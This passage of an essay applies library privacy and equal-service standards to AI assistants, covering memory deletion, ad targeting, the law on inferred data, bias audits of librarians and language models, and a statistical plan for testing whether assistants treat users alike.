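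OpenAI acknowledges that both displays are incomplete. The summary can omit details that are "less relevant" or unsuitable for a summary, and Sources may not show every factor that shaped a reply. Someone who finds nothing about their health in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT remembers nothing about it. This falls short of the library standard that patrons should know what data the library collects.

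Users may have to delete the same information in several places. Suppose Maria has told ChatGPT about her father's bipolar disorder and now wants that information deleted. She has to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she mentioned it, since deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the other. If the information is in an uploaded file, an archived chat or a connected email account, she has to deal with those separately. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. That limit is reasonable, and having to search so many places is a bigger obstacle. A single button that found and deleted every copy would remove it.

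The "Don't mention this again" option needs the most caution. Users could easily mistake it for deletion, but it only makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often and leaves the original source in place. It may suit someone who is tired of hearing about their divorce, but if the divorce still affects the answers, they lose the mentions that would have shown them this.

Users who don't want ChatGPT to remember anything can turn memory off or start a temporary chat, which doesn't create or update memories. A temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version before starting. In rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI may use limited safety-related context even when memory is off.

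The library rule on defaults probably has the largest practical effect, since most people leave settings alone. When Google let its Gemini assistant learn from past chats in August 2025, it switched the feature on by default. ALA would have a library ask first. Gemini had answered questions for years without the feature, just as patrons can borrow books without a reading history. That weakens any argument from Google that remembering is part of the service and therefore not "nonessential".

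### Advertising

Memory at least serves the person it's about. Advertising uses guesses about a person to benefit someone else, and people mind this much more. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated their comfort with the platform using conclusions about them to improve later conversations at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants felt they had made a bargain with the AI company, but not with advertisers or outside tools.

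OpenAI shows adverts to users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan because, according to the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, running the service for hundreds of millions of people is expensive. It matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to adverts, so someone looking up recipes may see one for meal kits. OpenAI labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answer, and promises that they don't influence it.

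ChatGPT users can turn off personalization, clear the data used for adverts and ask why they saw a particular advert, according to OpenAI's help pages. With personalization off, the adverts depend on the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that lets people decline personalization, and reports that advertisers get only total views and clicks and cannot see chats or memories. Search Engine Land covered a preview of the settings, which had a tab where users could see and delete the interests that the system had inferred from their responses to adverts.

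This comes fairly close to the library rules on sharing, because the conversations stay with OpenAI. But the adverts themselves can leak some information. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, explains that they can supply hints describing the conversations where their product is relevant. If a mattress company supplies the hint "trouble sleeping", it can infer, without seeing the chat, that anyone who reaches its website through the advert has probably been telling ChatGPT about their insomnia. The inference is less certain because the hints don't have to match exactly.

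OpenAI tries to keep adverts away from the most personal conversations. Its *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, include "sensitive user contexts" among the factors it considers in deciding whether an advert is appropriate. To apply this, the system has to guess whether a conversation is sensitive. That guess is acceptable provided the system makes it about the conversation, uses it only to withhold the advert, and then discards it.

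The two sides differ much more over what the information is used for. ALA's 2021 resolution opposes profiling people beyond what running the library requires, and an assistant doesn't need to choose an advert to answer a question about soup. The resolution's ban on trading data for money is harder to apply. Users of the free version can opt out of adverts if they accept fewer messages a day. But they can also turn off personalization and still use the free version, so they accept the lower limit mainly to avoid seeing adverts rather than to protect their data. If a user leaves personalization on, what they have told the assistant helps to fund the service, and ALA asks libraries never to make that exchange.

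A library can follow that principle because taxpayers or a university fund it. A company without adverts has to charge people or find the money elsewhere, and a subscription excludes those who can't pay. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of adverts. For companies that do carry adverts, a sensible compromise would be to base them only on the current conversation unless the user opts in to more.

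### The law on inferred data

The library rules don't bind AI companies, but some privacy laws do. The main question is whether those laws protect a guess about someone in the same way as something they said.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has stricter rules for sensitive data, including data that reveals someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific justification to use it. These rules often cover inferences too. The EU's Court of Justice has extended them to inferences in three cases, none of which concerned an AI assistant.

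In 2022 the court considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. People can infer someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the court held that the stricter rules applied. In 2023, in a case about Meta, it ruled that information about which websites people visit can also be sensitive, for example if they use a gay dating site. It didn't matter whether the conclusion was correct or whether Meta had wanted to draw it. In 2024 it ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if the medicine doesn't need a prescription and the customer may be buying it for somebody else.

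The pharmacy case is closest to an assistant's situation. If Maria asks about lithium on her father's behalf, a company that stores the question may hold health data about one of them, and not knowing which one doesn't exempt it from the rules. How far this reaches is unsettled. Almost any long conversation reveals something sensitive, and a rule requiring explicit consent for all such information would cover most of what people ask.

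California's Consumer Privacy Act takes a different approach and lists inferences as a kind of personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to these inferences, even if the business generated them itself or based them on public information. The business doesn't have to reveal its method if that is a trade secret.

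Under this definition, a profile entry such as "urban professional lifestyle" would count as personal information. A pattern in the activations that disappears when the conversation ends probably wouldn't, since nobody has used it to build a profile. The right to deletion is weaker, because the act lets people delete information that a business collected *from* them, which arguably excludes what the business inferred. On that reading, a company could delete Maria's messages and keep its conclusions about her, which is what someone who asks for deletion would want to prevent. Designers should delete both, even if the law doesn't require it.

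Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that being able to see and delete inferences isn't enough. They thought European law gave people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference in advance by explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

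The career advice that changed with the user's sport would fail this test on relevance alone, however well sports predict gender. The test can catch such advice even when the assistant guesses gender correctly, whereas a right of correction helps only when the guess is wrong. A woman who boxes can correct an assistant that assumes she is a man, but a netball player has no wrong guess to correct if the assistant rightly assumes she is a woman and steers her away from engineering.

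The proposal is hard to apply at the scale of a language model. A bank that scores loan applicants can justify each kind of inference in writing, because it uses perhaps a few dozen. A language model makes too many associations in every conversation for anyone to list, let alone justify in advance. The proposal can work for guesses that an assistant saves or that its developer deliberately builds in, such as an age prediction or a profile field for income. For other associations, the developer can only test whether they change the answers.

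## Testing whether an assistant treats people alike

In an audit study, researchers send requests that are identical except for a cue about the sender, then compare the replies. Researchers tested librarians this way well before they tested chatbots, and a designer can learn as much from the weaknesses of the librarian studies as from their results.

### Emails to librarians

In autumn 2005, Shachaf and Horowitz emailed 23 American university libraries under six invented names: Latoya Johnson, Rosa Manuz, Chang Su, Mary Anderson, Ahmed Ibrahim and Moshe Cohen. Each library received one email under each name, with questions such as what the city's population had been in 1963 and 1993. Replies to Moshe took less than a day on average, compared with three and a half days for Ahmed. In *Are virtual reference services color blind?* (2006), Shachaf and Horowitz concluded that librarians gave African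 Americans and Arabs worse service than the other groups.

Twenty-three emails per name is a small sample for these conclusions. Furlan (2007), in *Virtual Racism Rears its Head*, objected that a few odd cases could skew the averages. At least one reply to Ahmed took more than 18 days, which alone adds about 0.8 days to his average. The researchers also did not state whether the people scoring the replies knew which name each one was addressed to.

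A larger follow-up, *Service Equality in Virtual Reference* (Shachaf, Oltmann and Horowitz, 2008), analysed 676 emails to 142 academic and public libraries and found no significant differences in speed, accuracy or completeness. The one significant difference in courtesy was that librarians rarely called Chang Su by a first name, perhaps because they weren't sure which of the two names that was. The academic half of the sample appears to include the original study's 138 emails, since the dates and numbers match. If so, the earlier pattern faded once the researchers added 186 more.

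They went too far in taking this as support for the claim that all users get the same service. The public libraries received 176 emails with Black names and 176 with White names. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 percentage points in reply rates, and would usually miss a gap of four. Library managers also had to agree to take part, and fewer than a quarter did. Those who were confident in their staff may have been the most willing.

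Hamer repeated the exercise in 2021 with 144 emails to 24 English university libraries. Emails from "Ebunoluwa Nweke" got the worst service and those from "Zhao Jinghua" the best, although librarians often got Jinghua's name wrong. Goldstein (2022), in *Uneven Adherence to Professional Guidelines and Potential Ethnic Bias in Service Provision*, considered the claim of bias premature, because with so few emails split among six names, service would differ somewhat by chance. Vladoiu, Fichman and Liu (2023), in *Gender and racial bias in email reference services*, sent 1,960 emails to 505 American libraries and found that service was equitable overall. Librarians at times favoured the White woman and, in academic libraries, the Black man.

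The best evidence of a gap comes from a much bigger experiment. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) emailed 19,079 American school districts, libraries, sheriffs and other local offices. They used every valid address they could obtain, so the sample didn't depend on volunteers. Each email asked a simple question, such as what the opening hours were, and was sent under the name Jake Mueller, Greg Walsh, DeShawn Jackson or Tyrone Washington.

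The offices answered 72% of the emails with White names and 68% of those with Black names. The gap was 4.1 percentage points among the 4,894 libraries and 7.4 among sheriffs. Replies to the Black names were as long and as fast as replies to the White names, but only 68% of them used a greeting or the sender's name, compared with 74%.

A name can suggest class as well as race, so Giulietti and colleagues sent a second round of emails signed "Real Estate Agent". Across the two rounds, the same office was still about three percentage points less likely to answer an email signed with a Black name. They think prejudice explains this better than a guess about the sender's income. One job title can't rule out every other guess a reader might make from a name, but the distinction matters less when judging the service, because a librarian who ignores someone for sounding poor has also failed that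 person.

A gap of four points would also reconcile most of these results, because the smaller studies would usually have missed it.

### Language models as reference librarians

In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sent similar emails to six language models. They told each model that it was a "helpful, respectful, and honest librarian" at a particular university. The imaginary patrons asked about the city's population, the origin of the sports team's name or a special collection. Each email ended with a name and a patron type, such as faculty, undergraduate or outside user.

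The researchers collected about 2,500 replies from most of the models and tested whether they could identify the patron's group from the wording of a reply. They turned the replies into counts of common words, giving extra weight to words that few replies contained. They then trained a classifier on four fifths of the replies and used it to predict the patron's group for the rest. If a model writes the same way to everyone, the classifier will do no better than chance, which is half the time for sex and a sixth of the time for the six racial groups or the six patron types.

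The table shows the best score among the three kinds of classifier they tried.

| Model | Sex (chance 50%) | Race (chance 16.7%) | Patron type (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 27.7% |
| Ministral | 51.4% | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 51.7% | 17.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 16.4% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.7% | 19.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9% | 16.9% | 42.1% |

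For sex and race, only the two Llama results were statistically significant. The difference by sex was due to the word "dear", which Llama used in 66% of its replies to women and 48% of its replies to men. No single word explained the tiny difference by race.

Every model did, however, write differently to different types of patrons. Replies to faculty used the word "research" more often than replies to undergraduates did, and replies to outside users used "dear" less often. Wang and colleagues mostly regard this as ordinary professional adjustment to an audience, though they acknowledge that outside users might feel less welcome.

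The second audit, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026), added public libraries. It tested the three smaller models, which a library could run on its own computers. The public-library patrons wanted help with signing and returning a form, uploading a CV or recovering an email password. The classifiers found no significant differences by sex or race in the replies to these patrons. In the academic replies, "dear" appeared again at almost exactly the same rates. These are most likely the same replies analysed twice, because their average lengths and margins of error are identical in the two audits, so this probably isn't a second finding.

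The evidence on race is also weaker than it looks, because a model can hardly treat two groups differently if it can't tell them apart. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, so only the surname could suggest a patron's race, and many surnames suggest very little. According to census figures quoted by Giulietti and colleagues, 53% of Americans called Jackson were Black and 42% were White, so a Jackson could be in either group.

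In the 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues call their method a "necessary first screen". A model that passes has shown no detectable difference in how often it uses common words with each group, but it may still give one group less accurate facts or worse sources. The classifier looked at only the 50 most frequent content words, so it would be very unlikely to detect a model that gave every woman the wrong figure for a particular city's population in 1963.

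### Replaying real requests with different names

An earlier study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different names stored for the user and compared what the answers said. "First-person" fairness is fairness to the person typing, not to someone the model is assessing, such as a job applicant.

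One message was a request for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time when the stored name was Anthony and about half the time when it was Ashley.

A single pair of answers proves little, because ChatGPT can answer the same message differently twice. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

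net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If Anthony's answer is engineering 95% of the time and Ashley's answers are split evenly between engineering and education, 47.5% of the pairs (95% × 50%) have engineering for Anthony and education for Ashley. Another 2.5% (5% × 50%) have the reverse, so the net rate is 45%. If both names' answers were split evenly, each share would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

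The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality across all the messages. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users with female names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often.

Those averages are reassuring, but they could conceal a high rate on a small share of messages. If the net rate were 45% for one message in a hundred and zero for the rest, the overall rate would be 0.45%. The tested models, like those in both library audits, are also long out of date, so none of these results can show that a current assistant treats people alike.

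The study's most useful lesson for testers may be to hide from the grader which group received which answer. Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to judge whether pairs of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. When they told the model which answer had gone to which group, it flagged nearly every difference, and often still did after they swapped the labels. When they hid the groups, its ratings closely matched those of human raters on gender, but less closely on some kinds of racial bias.

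### What a test with names can miss

Dialect can be a cue, just as names can. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models made positive statements about African Americans but linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. The library audits couldn't have detected bias against a dialect, because all their emails were in standard English.

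In the library audits, each patron wrote one email to a model that had no other information about them. An assistant with memory can also use cues from earlier conversations, and cues that have no visible effect separately might have one together.

Testing only stated traits has the opposite weakness. It would have missed the effect that a sport in memory had on GPT-5's career advice.

Bias can also depend on a combination of traits. Suppose a model is curt with Black women but not with Black men or White women. Testing sex and race separately would make the effect look smaller than it is. The library audits had only about 208 replies per model for each combination of sex and race.

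### A test plan

This section proposes a plan for designers that no library body has issued. The running example is a user who writes, "I've just been prescribed lithium. What do I need to watch out for?"

1. Choose the cues. Start with what the assistant really receives, which may include names, dialect, jobs, hobbies and the topics of earlier conversations. Use several examples of each, because any single one may have associations of its own. In the experiment by Giulietti and colleagues, DeShawn Jackson got replies to 69% of his emails and Tyrone Washington to 67%, a difference that was itself statistically significant. Include some combinations of traits.

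2. Write matched requests. They should be things that people actually ask, and the tester should know what a good answer contains. Everything except the cue has to stay the same. Add a few requests where a stated trait ought to change the answer, such as a question about a medicine from someone who says she is pregnant. Otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by ignoring everything users tell it.

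3. Vary stated and implied traits separately. Send the lithium question with no cue, then with a name that implies the trait, then with the trait stated outright. Do this with the cue in the message and again with it in memory. The version with no cue shows whether one group is getting less than the usual answer or another is getting more.

4. Score correctness and completeness as well as tone. Write the checklist before seeing any replies. For lithium it would include the ibuprofen warning, the need for regular blood tests and the signs of a dangerous level. Remove names and other clues from the replies so that graders can't tell who received them. Keep the score for tone separate, or a warm reply may get away with leaving out the ibuprofen. Look at the overall level too, since an assistant that forgets the warning half the time for everybody is treating people equally badly.

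5. Check with probes, if the model's activations are available. They come last because they help to explain a result but can't replace it. If the answers differ, a probe may show whether the model represents the trait, which helps the developer decide what to repair. If the answers don't differ and the probe finds no trace of the trait either, the cue may have been too weak to test anything.

### How many requests to send

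Suppose the ibuprofen warning appears in 72% of the replies to one group and 68% of the replies to another. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level). The usual formula for the number of requests per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two rates are p₁ and p₂. With 0.68 and 0.72, the calculation is:

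n = 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.2016) / 0.0016 ≈ 2,050

So the tester needs about 2,050 requests per group, or 4,100 in total. The size of the gap affects this number most, because the formula squares it. Detecting a difference between 68% and 78% would take only about 300 requests per group, while detecting one between 68% and 70% would take about 8,400. Of the library studies, only the experiment by Giulietti and colleagues was large enough to detect a four-point gap reliably. Even Vladoiu and colleagues, who sent 1,960 emails, had fewer than half the number needed.

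Sending the lithium question 2,050 times for each group would satisfy the formula, but the result would apply only to that question. It's better to spread the requests over hundreds of different questions. The total then has to go up somewhat, because replies to the same question tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than replies to different questions.

The number of requests also has to go up if the tester makes many comparisons. With 20 comparisons and a 5% significance level, a false alarm is likely even if the assistant treats everyone alike. In the 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues made nine comparisons for each trait in each kind of library, so they divided 5% by nine and used a significance level of 0.56%. At that level, detecting a difference between 68% and 72% takes about 3,400 requests per group.

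Finding no significant gap doesn't prove that the groups were treated equally, as the 2008 library study showed. Even if both groups in a test of this size got the warning at the same rate, the margin of error would be almost three percentage points either way. The tester should publish that margin with the result.

### Which differences are failures

A good assistant's replies should differ between users in some cases. The test for traits given earlier, which starts with whether the need depends on the trait, identifies most of these cases.

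| Difference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One set of names gets the ibuprofen warning less often | Failure | Everyone taking lithium needs it |
| Suggested careers change with the sport in memory | Failure | The sport isn't evidence of suitability |
| Someone who writes in African American English gets a less detailed answer | Failure | Dialect doesn't show how much a person wants to know |
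| Women see "dear" more often than men | Minor failure | The need doesn't turn on sex, but nobody loses information |
| A professor gets a link to a subscription database and a visitor gets a free source | Legitimate | Their stated roles determine what they can open |
| A user who has said she is pregnant gets different advice about isotretinoin | Legitimate | The right answer depends on it |

The hardest cases are like one that Wang and colleagues found when comparing patron types. Models gave faculty slightly more detail about census data, which they suggest is because faculty are likely to care about research methods. But a professor and a visitor who ask for a city's population in the same two years are asking for the same two numbers. The professor may be settling a bet, and the visitor may be writing a local history. An assistant can give each person the figures and the source, and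 offer more detail.

Before running the test, designers should decide how large a gap they will tolerate, because once they see the result they may be tempted to call it negligible. The limit should depend on what people lose. A gap of four percentage points in greetings is not urgent, but if a million people in the worse-off group ask about a medicine, the same gap in safety warnings means 40,000 of them miss a warning they would have received under another name.

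Wang and colleagues recommend repeating these audits because each new version of a model may behave differently. A change to the assistant's memory is also reason enough to repeat them, even if the model stays the same, because the assistant will then be answering with cues it didn't have last time.
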